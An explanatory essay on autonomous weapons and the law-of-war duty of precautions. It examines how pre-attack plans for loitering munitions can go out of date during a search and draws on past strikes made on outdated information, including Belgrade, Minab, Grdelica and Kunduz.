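# When Plans for Autonomous Weapon Attacks Go Out of Date Before the Strike

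## Autonomous weapons, attack planning and the rules on precautions

An army wants to destroy enemy tanks but does not know exactly where they are. Its staff mark out a search area, judge that strikes there would be lawful, and launch a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles an area searching for a target and destroys itself when it strikes. After launch, no person makes any further decisions. The drone's software compares sensor readings with a stored description of a tank, and when the two match, the drone dives.

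In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former US State Department lawyer, considers a drone that has 24 hours to search 100 square miles. If it finds a tank in an open field where fighting is going on, civilians are unlikely to be close by. The harm to civilians could be much greater if the tank is driving through a town, and an operator who is not watching may be unaware of the danger. Trumbull adds that such a munition may strike hours or days after activation, and miles from where it set out.

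The pre-attack plan consists of the staff's factual findings, legal judgments and precautions, all completed before the launch. The time between activation and a strike is the interval. During the interval the plan can go out of date even if the sensors work perfectly. For example, the drone may find a real tank after the street around it has filled with people. A bad sensor is a different problem. Trumbull also imagines a drone that mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle, a flaw that is equally dangerous throughout the flight.

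### What makes a weapon autonomous

States have never agreed on one definition of an autonomous weapon system (AWS), though the working definitions differ little. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sets out the main ones. The US Department of Defense defines an AWS as a system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". In June 2026 the chair of the UN expert group that discusses these weapons in Geneva proposed a similar text that adds "identify" to "select" and "engage". Activation is the human act after which the weapon can select and strike targets by itself.

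*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains how autonomous weapons work. Sensors measure signals such as heat, shape, movement, sound or radar emissions. The weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile, which is a stored description of a type of target. A profile might combine the shape, radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore chooses the type of target in advance, but not the specific target or when and where the weapon will strike it.

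Weapons like this have been in service for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles, dates from 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, flies into a preset area, compares the radar signals it detects with a library of hostile ones, and attacks a match without further human confirmation. According to the ICRC, armed forces have mostly used AWS against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and with a human supervisor who can step in. It worries that the range of targets and places is now widening.

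A guided missile fired at a chosen target is not an AWS, however sophisticated its guidance, because a person has already selected the target and the sensors only help the missile reach it. A missile that homes on radar signals is therefore an ordinary guided weapon when a crew fires it at one known radar. But if the crew widen its settings so that it may home on any radar of a given type within a search area, it starts to work much as a Harpy does. The status of mines is also disputed. The ICRC counts them as rudimentary AWS because a passing person or vehicle sets them off. Sari excludes them, as do many in the Geneva talks, on the ground that a mine merely reacts and does not choose between possible targets.

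Software that only advises people also falls outside the definition. Project Maven, a US programme, labels objects in video and satellite images for analysts. Israel's Habsora system cross-checks data sources to suggest targets. Such software may well put old or mistaken information into a plan, but a person still makes at least one decision between its output and a strike.

### From a list of candidates to a strike

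Armed forces usually select a target in several steps. Under NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, staff doing deliberate (planned) targeting start from the commander's guidance, find objects of interest and build a file on each. They check that the intelligence is accurate and current, then ask whether the object is a lawful target and whether their rules of engagement allow an attack on it. Before a target reaches the final list, they estimate the civilian harm and weigh it against the military gain. Even after approval, the crew carrying out the attack must positively identify the object, by eye or with electronic equipment, as the one on the list.

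Dynamic targeting is for targets that turn up or come into view too late for this process. The same questions arise, but staff have less time to answer them and often less detailed information. NATO's sequence for dynamic targeting is find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

An AWS changes who does what in either process:

| Step | Strike on an object that people chose | Strike by an AWS such as the Harpy |
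|---|---|---|
| Find | Staff or crew locate a particular object | Staff choose a type of object and an area; the weapon locates the object |
| Verify | Staff check that this object is a lawful target | Staff check the type; a match stands in for a check on the object |
| Estimate civilian harm | Staff estimate it for a known target | Staff estimate it for any strike that could occur in the area and period |
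| Approve | A commander approves an attack on this object | A commander approves the search; a match triggers the strike |
| Identify | The crew confirm the target just before they fire | The weapon compares sensor data with the target profile |
| Strike | The crew fire | The weapon strikes |

An autonomous weapon takes over the last steps of the targeting process. Sari thinks it is unrealistic, for now, to expect a deployed weapon to run the whole process, because it would need something like the computing power and intelligence feeds of a headquarters and would have to judge how far to trust a source. People still estimate the civilian harm, but they have to do it early and for strikes they cannot yet picture. There is also no crew to take a last look at the target. When a Harpy finds a match, there is good reason to think that a hostile radar is transmitting, but the match is no evidence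 about whether a bus has parked next to the radar since the estimate was made.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction, a basic rule of the law of armed conflict, means that attackers may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality, another basic rule, forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The harm and the advantage are both forecasts, and a commander whose forecast turns out wrong has not necessarily broken the law. As Trumbull explains in his Lieber Institute article, commanders must make reasonable, good-faith judgments based on the information they have or reasonably should have.

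Precautions are the practical steps that make the other two rules work. Their fullest statement is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article opens with a duty of constant care to spare civilians, which covers military operations in general and so reaches beyond attacks. It then gives those who plan or decide upon an attack three duties:

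- to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective (target verification);
- to take all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and tactics, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm;
- to refrain from launching an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm.

Attackers must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Finally, they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. The ICRC takes this last duty as evidence that instructions issued beforehand are never enough on their own.

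The proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, so Sari points out that verification has to come before the weighing of harm. But with a loitering drone, the staff weigh the harm before anyone knows which tank it will find.

The word "feasible" limits several of the duties. It means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Some states declared their own understanding of the word when they joined the Protocol (the World Intellectual Property Organization reproduces the declarations in its database of laws). Belgium declared that military considerations count as much as humanitarian ones. Algeria tied feasibility to the information and means available at the time. Austria went further in the commander's favour by treating the information "actually available at the time of the decision"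 as decisive. The ICRC expects more effort from commanders, who it says must do everything feasible to obtain up-to-date information until the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. This difference matters little for an artillery shell that lands within a minute, but it could determine whether anyone has to keep watching the area while a drone searches for a day.

### Who has to follow the rules

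Most states are parties to the Protocol, 175 of them as of June 2025 according to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Among these non-parties, the United States makes the Phalanx, Israel makes the Harpy, and Turkey makes the Kargu-2, a loitering munition that UN investigators reported in use in Libya in 2020.

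States outside the Protocol must still obey customary law, the unwritten rules formed by general state practice that states accept as law. The ICRC's online casebook describes the customary rules on the conduct of hostilities as parallel to the Protocol and applicable in both international and internal conflicts. The ICRC's study of custom has a counterpart to each Article 57 duty, including the duty to cancel or suspend. Trumbull, writing about the United States, names distinction and proportionality as binding custom but does not mention precautions in the same sentence. The main authority for precautions is the ICRC study, which Sari also relies on in treating target verification as custom. So the lack of ratification does not free an American or Israeli planner from these duties, though there may be more room to argue about their exact content.

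### Why an object's status depends on the moment

An object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Its destruction, capture or neutralisation must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature. Other objects qualify only temporarily. A hotel becomes a military objective by use when troops sleep in it, a bridge by purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hill by location when holding it matters to the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only during that use, and an attack on it afterward is an attack on a civilian object. If there is doubt whether a house,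 school or similar object is in military use, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that it is not.

None of this fits easily into a target profile. A truck full of soldiers and a truck full of fleeing families may have the same shape and heat signature. Purpose is even harder to capture, since it depends on what the enemy intends to do. A tank is a much safer subject for a profile because it looks like little else, and Trumbull and the ICRC agree that its status is unlikely to change during a search. But the second test applies to tanks as it does to hotels, so destroying a particular tank must still offer an advantage at the time of the strike. A tank's status also settles only the question of distinction, not proportionality, which depends on who is near the tank and can change in minutes.

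### Three questions about time

The rules all refer to circumstances "at the time", but in an AWS attack at least two moments could count as that time. For this reason, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) class AWS as time-delay weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They note that people who argue from what is feasible "at the time" do not specify whether they mean when the weapon is activated or when it reaches the target area. Lawyers also disagree about which of these moments begins the attack.

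States had not yet set out detailed positions when Boulanin and colleagues wrote. The prevailing view was that the answer depends on the surroundings. In a static or controlled area without civilians, people can safely judge further ahead, whereas in a changeable or populated one the judgment has to come closer to the use of force. That is sensible as far as it goes, but it gives a commander no number of hours. The study breaks the problem into three questions:

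1. How far in advance may people make the legal assessment?
2. Under what circumstances may they assume that it stays valid after activation?
3. Must someone keep assessing the attack, or assess it afresh, once the weapon is active?

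## How a plan goes out of date after activation

How long a legal assessment stays valid depends partly on what can change while the weapon is searching, how quickly, and whether the weapon or anyone else would notice. Sensors may detect a crowd gathering next to the target, but they usually don't detect a change in the enemy's intentions or the attacker's own orders, because the target looks the same.

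Some changes only make the plan too cautious, as when a market closes and the shoppers go home. Others are dangerous because the strike would now be unlawful or would violate an order issued since the launch.

### What can change

An object that is a target only because of its use can lose that status without any visible sign. Trumbull mentions bridges and mobile phone towers, which may stop being military objectives once they no longer contribute to the enemy's military action. Suppose an enemy brigade sends its orders over a civilian phone tower in the morning and switches to its own radios at noon. A drone that finds the tower at three o'clock detects the same mast and the same kind of signal as in the morning. A camera might do better with a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry troops, but only if it records the soldiers getting out, because ten minutes later it would show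 only a parked truck.

Civilians near the target are easier to detect, at least outdoors. A camera or heat sensor may pick up families walking along the road past a tank, but it will probably miss people sheltering in the cellar of the next house. The Harpy's radar receiver cannot detect people at all. The ICRC also counts indirect harm that the attacker can reasonably foresee, which can increase even if nothing near the target changes. If a power line across town fails, the substation beside the tank may become a hospital's only supply. Damaging the substation would then do far more harm than the staff estimated.

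The military advantage of a strike depends on the rest of the battle. The ICRC describes loitering weapons that attack enemy radars as part of a larger air attack on an air-defence system, where each strike gets some of its value from the whole operation. If the commander calls off the bombers an hour after launching the loitering weapons, destroying a radar may still help a later raid, but it no longer clears the way for aircraft already in the air. The radar is still transmitting, so it still matches the weapon's target profile, but the same civilian harm could now be excessive because the strike offers less military advantage.

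A fighter's legal status can also change after activation. Soldiers become protected when they surrender or when a wound leaves them defenceless, and the ICRC notes that this can happen within seconds. In sensor data, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may resemble one who is about to shoulder it and fire. States also disagree about the white flag, which Belgium and France treat as surrender and Canada and the United States treat as a wish to negotiate. Civilians who join the fighting lose their protection, but only for as long as they take a direct part. These changes matter most for weapons aimed at people, but a tank's crew can surrender too, and their tank will still match its target profile.

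People far from the target can also forbid an attack that was lawful at launch. A ceasefire that takes effect at noon applies to a drone launched at nine, but the drone's sensors can't detect it. The same is true of a new entry on a no-strike list, where US commands record protected places such as hospitals, schools, embassies and refugee camps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to US forces, requires staff to check targets against the latest list before an attack. It also treats delay in passing on changes as a source of unnecessary civilian harm. If an aid group opens a clinic after the launch and the command lists it, any copy of the list on the drone is out of date until someone updates it. Some entries protect relations with allies or local people and reflect no legal prohibition, but striking them would still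 violate orders.

### Why longer and wider searches carry more risk

According to the ICRC, changes become larger and more likely as the duration, the area and the pace of events increase. Trumbull's drone, which has 24 hours to search 100 square miles for tanks, shows how these factors combine. A full day includes the morning traffic, the school run, the market and the hours when almost everyone is indoors, so an estimate of civilian harm that fits one of these will not fit the others. A tank moving at 20 miles an hour can cross a square of that area, ten miles on each side, in half an hour, so a tank last seen in an open field can reach the town long before the drone finds it. If the front line is also moving, refugees, ambulances and troops change position during the search, and commanders issue new orders more often.

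A longer search adds risk because it leaves more time for something to happen in any one place. Widening the search area adds more places where something could happen, and the staff will probably know less about each of them.

Whether a plan goes out of date also depends on the type of target. A tank's status changes only if something drastic happens, such as capture by the attacker's own troops, but a hotel full of soldiers may become protected again as soon as they leave. For this reason, the ICRC rejects any sweeping classification of objects as military in advance, with a partial exception for objects that are military by nature.

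### An illustrative model

A simple calculation gives a feel for the size of the problem. It is only an illustration, and the rates in it are invented. Suppose that invalidating changes arrive at random, at a constant rate r, and that a single one is enough to make the plan fail. The probability that the plan still holds at time t after activation is then

exp(−rt),

where exp means a power of the number e, about 2.718. With a 2% chance of change each hour, r is 0.02, and the plan still holds after 24 hours with probability exp(−0.48), or 0.62. Multiplying 0.98 by itself 24 times gives the same answer.

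The drone may well strike before the 24 hours are up, while the plan is fresher. If a strike is equally likely at any moment of a search lasting T hours, the average probability that the plan is out of date when the drone strikes is

1 − (1 − exp(−rT)) / (rT).

For the 24-hour search this comes to about 21%, or roughly one strike in five.

To keep the risk below 5% throughout the search, a commander would have to end it after about 2.5 hours. If the 5% applied to the average risk over the whole search, the drone could fly for about five hours. The law of armed conflict sets no such percentage. Boulanin and colleagues report that, in the UN talks of 2020, the chair noted only that human judgment had to be "reasonably temporally proximate to an attack".

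Suppose that someone rechecks the whole plan every hour and stops the attack if the plan has failed. No strike then relies on a check more than an hour old, and the average risk falls to about 1%. There is still a 38% chance that something invalidates the plan within 24 hours, but the usual result is now a cancelled search instead of a bad strike. The 1% figure assumes that the checks are accurate and that their results reach the weapon at once. If the information is half an hour old when it arrives, the average risk doubles to about 2%.

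A smaller area also lowers the risk. If the rate is proportional to the area, halving the area cuts the rate to 1% an hour. This lowers the risk as much as halving the time would, because the formula depends only on the product of rate and time.

| Search | Chance that the plan holds at the end | Average chance that it is out of date at the strike |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, whole area | 62% | 21% |
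| 24 hours, half the area | 79% | 11% |
| 2.5 hours, whole area | 95% | 2.5% |
| 24 hours, whole area, hourly refresh | 98% (since the last check) | 1% |

In the model, a plan is likely to stay valid longer if the target's own status is stable. If the different kinds of change arrive independently, their rates add up. For a tank, the 2% might consist of 0.1% for a change in the tank's own status, 1.5% for civilians arriving, 0.2% for a loss of military advantage and 0.2% for new orders. For a hotel that troops may leave at any time, the rate for a change in the target's status might be 3%, which brings the total to 4.9%. The plan to strike the hotel would then have only a 31% chance of still being valid after 24 hours. Even for the tank, though, nearly all of the risk remains because it comes from the surroundings.

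### Where the model goes wrong

The arrival rate is the weakest part of the model. The Joint Chiefs' instruction gives no hourly rates at which civilians arrive near a target, and even the estimates of civilian harm have been tested little against results. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* reports that a Joint Staff study called for such testing in 2010 and that a follow-on study did so again in 2018. Without data, a planner could defend a rate of 0.2% an hour or one of 10%, which would put the average risk for the 24-hour search anywhere from about 2% to about 62%. With a range that wide, planners can use the model to compare two search plans, but not to certify either as safe.

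The rate at which plans go out of date also varies over the day. Suppose it is 0.5% an hour during 12 hours of night and 3.5% an hour during 12 hours of day. The average is still 2% an hour, and a 24-hour plan still has a 62% chance of holding to the end. But the average risk that the plan is out of date at the strike is about 13% for a drone launched at dusk and 27% for one launched at dawn, because the first spends its early hours over quiet streets. Trumbull suggests night flights as one way to reduce civilian harm, and these figures support this for searches that finish before morning. Other changes come at times that planners know in advance, such as the end of the school day or the start of an agreed ceasefire. Planners shouldn't model these changes with a random rate, because staff can end the search beforehand.

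Combat probably raises the rate. Shelling makes people flee, and an early strike by the drone's own side may bring rescuers and relatives into the street. A rate measured in a quiet week would then be too low for the day of the attack. There is also an error in the other direction. In the model a failed plan never recovers, but in reality a crowd may disperse before the drone arrives.

The treatment of area is even more doubtful. A crowd in one corner of the search area makes no difference to a strike ten miles away. The ICRC wants users of an AWS to ensure that every strike it could make would be lawful. By that standard, a change anywhere in the area counts, so the risk does grow with the area. But the likelihood that the actual strike goes wrong depends only on changes that affect the object struck. If the 100 square miles consist of 20 districts and the changes fall evenly among them,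 each district has a rate of 0.1% an hour, and the average risk drops from 21% to about 1%.

That figure is too optimistic, since tanks and fleeing civilians tend to use the same roads. But it does show that a smaller area is not automatically safer. If the staff cut the area in half but keep the busy half, a strike that does take place is at least as likely to go wrong. The scaling does not apply to a ceasefire, which covers the whole area at once, however small the area is.

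### How armed forces keep their information current

US rules offer some evidence of how long different facts stay reliable. The 2015 instruction describes estimates of civilian harm as "perishable". Under it, commands should ensure that the imagery behind an estimate is no more than 90 days old. A commander may extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change in the civilian objects nearby. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) already contained the same two limits. These limits make sense for buildings. In the model, a 90-day limit with a 5% tolerance would suit a change that happens about once in five years, whereas a rate of 2% an hour means one change every 50 hours.

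For people, the instruction uses tables of population density, which give the number of people per 1,000 square feet in each type of building. Commands may set separate figures for day, evening and night, and may use better local information where they have it. A casualty estimate refined this way is valid only as long as staff maintain both the identification of the target and the data on civilian activity around it. Taken literally, this means a refined estimate for a town would lapse when surveillance of the town stopped, even if the drone had hours left to search.

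The estimates also leave out much of what changes fastest. Analysts do not count unknown passers-by or cars on the road, because they cannot predict them well enough. They must count people in the open only when their presence is predictable, such as in rush-hour traffic, at a football match or in a parade. Even the latest estimate would therefore not include a refugee column that set off without warning.

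The procedure for updating an object's use is much slower. When a protected site becomes a lawful target, for example because the enemy stores weapons in a school, the Joint Chiefs recommend periodic reviews of the intelligence. Commands should seek to remove the site's protected entry from the database only after 12 months with no sign that the site is returning to its original function. The Joint Chiefs have since revised the instruction, so the current limits may differ. A training syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a July 2024 edition.

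Data on civilian activity often take the form of a "pattern of life", a baseline of what is normal in a place. The international force in Afghanistan gave this work more priority after 2009, according to CNA (2018), a US research organisation. Staff used intelligence and reconnaissance to learn what ordinary activity looked like, so that troops would be less likely to mistake it for a threat. Together with other changes in planning and training, this reduced the civilian casualties that the force caused, with no apparent harm to its missions. CNA's evidence is only partly relevant to outdated plans, because misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, and a person can misidentify a target even with current information.

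For a drone with a day to search, planners could use a pattern of life to learn when the market usually fills and when the streets empty, then replace the constant rate with one that varies by time of day. A pattern of life helps much less with departures from routine. Collecting one for 100 square miles also takes far more surveillance than collecting one for a single compound, and fighting may disrupt the routine before the drone arrives.

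### Missiles and shells also have an interval

Trumbull notes that long-range conventional weapons involve some of the same uncertainty, since circumstances can change between launch and detonation. Artillery shells land too soon for much to change, but a cruise missile flying at 500 miles an hour takes two hours to reach a target 1,000 miles away, which is long enough for a street to fill with people. If the plan had a 2% chance of failing each hour, it would have about a 4% chance of failing during the flight. The true rate would probably be lower, because only changes at one place or to the orders for one attack could matter.

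An autonomous weapon may cope better when its target has moved. A missile aimed at the coordinates of a mobile radar hits whatever is there when it arrives, even if the radar has driven off and a civilian truck has taken its place. A Harpy dives only if it detects a radar transmitting. This check before the strike can catch this common failure, but it cannot detect a ceasefire or a family in the cellar.

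The main difference is that staff can find out more beforehand about a missile strike than about a search for tanks by loitering drones. They know where a missile will hit and, to within minutes, when, so they can study that one building, apply the population figures for that hour and keep a surveillance drone overhead during the flight. For a search, they have to estimate the harm for every road and village where a tank might turn up, at every hour of the day. New information is also harder to act on during a search. If a school opens as a shelter, an officer can compare its address with the aim points of the missiles in flight. For loitering drones, the officer needs to know which search areas include the school, which of the drones are still flying, and whether a tank might drive past.

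## Past strikes made on old or overtaken information

The strikes at Belgrade, Minab, Grdelica and Kunduz were made on old or overtaken information, and each has a substantial public record. People chose the targets in all four, so none was an AWS attack. The cases show how newer information can fail to reach the person able to stop a strike, but not how often an AWS would go wrong in the same way.

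### Information already old at launch

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The crew meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency a few hundred metres away. That July, CIA director George Tenet told the House intelligence committee that intelligence officers had tried to locate the procurement agency's street address on maps, using a method far too rough for aiming bombs, and had picked the wrong building. Staff then checked the location against databases that should have flagged an embassy, but these still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996, although American officials had since visited the new one.

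Only the second error, the outdated database, came from old information. The map work would have been wrong on any date, but a current database would probably have caught the mistake. One intelligence officer suspected that the agency was a block away from the chosen building and telephoned the task force in Naples to say so, but the senior officers who could have called off the strike never heard about it. China has never accepted that the bombing was a mistake.

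The strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, is a clearer example. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Iranian officials counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168.

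The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door, which Iran's Revolutionary Guard runs. Satellite images described by the legal journal Just Security show that between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off and painted in bright colours, and playgrounds were added. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that, according to the preliminary findings of a US military investigation, officers at US Central Command had used the agency's outdated data to draw up the coordinates for a Tomahawk cruise missile.

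The United States has not published that investigation, so the finding rests on what officials told reporters. In September, a UN fact-finding mission gave the finding some independent support. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission's experts concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and ruled out both a stray missile and spillover from the attack on the base. That is what one would expect if the target list was wrong and the missile worked, though it doesn't establish why the school was on the list. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US State Department rejected the mission's report.

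Some commentators want to wait for the full inquiry. *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex"* (2026), an essay on a Duke University site, stresses that key facts are missing. It cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, who told Congress that the building stood on an active cruise missile base. However, Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a satellite image from 1 December 2025 that shows a wall between the school and the compound, and people in front of the school.

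That image was 89 days old on the day of the strike, so it would just have met the Joint Chiefs' 90-day limit for imagery. Anyone could also have found the school online, as Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". If the sources are right, the staff knew that the data were old, but not necessarily that the data were wrong. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Iran*, argued that using outdated intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions.

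AI software helped US forces process targets in the war, but it only advised people. The internal inquiry attributed the mistake to human error. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* doubts that human error can easily be separated from the software's role, because such software shapes how people process intelligence and make decisions.

An AWS attack could involve the same kind of error. Suppose that staff send a loitering munition to look for missile launchers around the Minab base, and their map labels the school as barracks. Even if the drone never mistakes a school for a launcher, the school would be missing from the no-strike list and its children from the estimate of civilian harm. Checking the plan every hour would not help if each check used the same database. Shortening the search would not help much either, since the embassy's address had been wrong for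 about three years and the school's label for roughly ten.

### The train on the Grdelica bridge

On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, and the plan went out of date while the bomb was falling. NATO believed Yugoslav forces were using the bridge to supply their troops in Kosovo. The crew released a guided bomb from several miles away and watched the bridge on a screen through the bomb's guidance system. A passenger train came into view just before impact, too late for the crew to steer the bomb away, and it cut one of the carriages in half.

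The bridge was still standing, so the crew aimed a second bomb at the end opposite the one the train had come from. But the first explosion had pushed the train forward along the bridge, and the second bomb hit part of the train too. At least ten people died in the two strikes.

General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, told reporters the next day that the crew had less than a second to react to the first sight of the train. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who analysed the cockpit video, argued that NATO had shown it at several times its real speed and that the crew had longer. A committee that reviewed the air campaign for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered both accounts in its final report of 2000. It thought the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds even on Wenz's figures.

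The committee accepted that the bridge was a legitimate target and that the crew had not aimed at the train. It saw no sufficient basis for a criminal investigation of the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second bomb, but agreed to recommend against an investigation. Amnesty International was harsher in *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?*, its report on the campaign that year, and argued that NATO should have stopped the attack once the crew knew they had hit a train.

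This disagreement matters for weapons that can strike more than once. After the first bomb, the crew knew something the original plan had not included, and they made a new decision to release the second. If an operator activates several loitering munitions against a bridge, the second may dive a minute after the first without anyone making such a decision. Software might spot a train faster than a person watching a screen, but only if its designers had thought to make it look for trains, and no software can divert a bomb in the last fraction of a second. The case is not evidence about long searches, because the crew had already chosen the bridge and knew when each bomb would land.

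### Warnings during the attack on the Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015 a US AC-130 gunship shelled a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, killing 42 people. An AC-130 circles its target and fires cannon from its side. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to US and Afghan forces four days earlier, and US forces had put the hospital on their no-strike list. People at the hospital telephoned to say what was happening while the attack was still going on.

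The crew were looking for an Afghan intelligence service building that Taliban fighters had reportedly seized. They had taken off in a hurry, without a full briefing and without the no-strike list on board. In flight, an equipment fault cut off the aircraft's video, email and electronic messages, leaving the crew with only voice radio. They then moved away from their usual orbit because they thought someone had fired a missile at them. From there, the coordinates they had been given led their sensors to an open field, and they picked the hospital, the nearest large building that fitted a spoken description.

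General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, gave most of the following times at a press briefing in November 2015. The others come from the call log that MSF published the same month.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:07 a.m. | The crew send their headquarters at Bagram the coordinates of the building. Nobody there notices that they match the hospital's entry on the no-strike list. |
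| 2:08 | The aircraft opens fire. |
| 2:19–2:20 | MSF telephones US forces to say that the hospital is under attack. |
| 2:32 | MSF's New York office calls a contact at the Pentagon. |
| 2:37 | Headquarters realises the mistake. By Campbell's account, the aircraft has already stopped firing. |
| 2:52 | An officer of the NATO mission replies to MSF that he still does not know what happened. |

According to the US timeline, the first warning call came about 12 minutes into a 29-minute attack, and the aircraft kept firing for roughly 17 more minutes. MSF says the attack lasted at least an hour, which would mean the aircraft kept firing for even longer after the warnings began.

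US Central Command published its investigation in April 2016. It attributed the attack to human errors, made worse by procedural and equipment failures, and found that some of those involved had broken both their rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It did not call the attack a war crime because it concluded that nobody had knowingly attacked a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. MSF did not get the independent inquiry it wanted.

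The Kunduz strike shows that having a person watch an attack may not be enough to prevent a mistake. Trained people watched the building throughout the attack and could have stopped firing at any moment, but they did not know that it was a hospital. The officer who took MSF's call knew that a hospital was under fire, but needed to find out which aircraft was attacking it. Identifying the attacker could be harder with an AWS, because there may be no crew to ask and several weapons may be searching the same area. However, a weapon that matches radar signals would not make the gunship crew's mistake of picking a building from a vague description.

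### Missiles steered away after release

Operators sometimes have time to divert a missile after launch, but only seconds. During its 2008–09 war in Gaza, Israel's military released footage in which an operator steers a missile into open ground after civilians come into view near the target. For example, a missile that averages 400 metres a second takes 20 seconds to travel eight kilometres. If the operator needs three seconds to notice someone and react, and the missile needs five more to fly clear, the operator can save only people who appear in the first 12 seconds.

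Even an attentive crew may kill someone who enters the strike area late. On 26 March 2018 a British Reaper drone fired at three Islamic State fighters in eastern Syria, and a civilian on a motorbike crossed into the strike area at the last moment. In May, Britain's defence secretary told Parliament that the missile had killed the motorcyclist along with the fighters.

These two cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because armed forces have an obvious reason to publish the strikes they stopped. They do show that an operator who is already watching the right place and controls the missile directly can act on a visible change within seconds.

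### Incidents with autonomous weapons

Two accidents with the Phalanx naval gun come closest to an autonomous weapon striking on an outdated assumption. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the crew of the American frigate *Jarrett* had switched on its Phalanx in automatic mode to stop missiles. The battleship *Missouri*, sailing nearby, then released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*.

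The second accident happened at an exercise in the Pacific in June 1996. The Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* was supposed to shoot at a practice target that an American A-6 aircraft was towing, but it shot down the A-6 instead. Both airmen ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within the gun's reach.

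No civilians were nearby in either accident, and neither weapon was searching for targets over a wide area. No published investigation appears to cover an AWS that searched on land and then either struck or broke off after civilians had arrived, a ceasefire had begun or the target had lost its military use. The UN experts who reported the Kargu-2 in Libya did not establish that the weapon had selected its own target in any particular strike.

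The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that such strikes do not happen. Armed forces rarely publish the settings or flight records of these weapons, and a loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes. If a Harpy hit a radar an hour after the commander cancelled the raid, an outsider would see a destroyed radar and have no reason to suspect a mistake.

### Where the newer information was

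In most of these cases the attacker's own side had the newer information, or could easily have got it, before the harm was done:

| Strike | Newer information | Who had it | Why it did not stop the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | The embassy's new address | US officials who had visited | Nobody had entered it in the targeting databases |
| Minab | The building was a school | The public, through satellite images and the school's website | Staff reportedly bypassed warnings to re-verify old data |
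| Grdelica, first bomb | A train was arriving | The crew, just before impact | Too little time to steer away |
| Grdelica, second bomb | A train was on the bridge | The crew | They chose a new aim point and attacked again |
| Kunduz | The building was a hospital, and under fire | MSF and US headquarters | Nobody linked it to the aircraft in time |

Only the first bomb at Grdelica left almost no time for anyone to act. In the other cases, a longer interval would have given people more time to pass on what they knew, but nothing suggests they would have used it. For example, the embassy's new address had been available for about three years without being entered in a targeting database.

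## Whether planners can finish their legal duties before activation

In Belgrade and Minab, staff could have finished checking the target before launch because they had chosen a particular building. Staff who send a drone to look for tanks have no particular tank to check. They can decide beforehand that enemy tanks are lawful targets and that strikes in the search area would not cause excessive harm, but someone or something must still establish that those judgments apply to the object the drone finds. Lawyers disagree about whether planners can fulfil all their legal duties before the drone finds it, partly because they disagree about when an attack begins.

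### When an attack begins and ends
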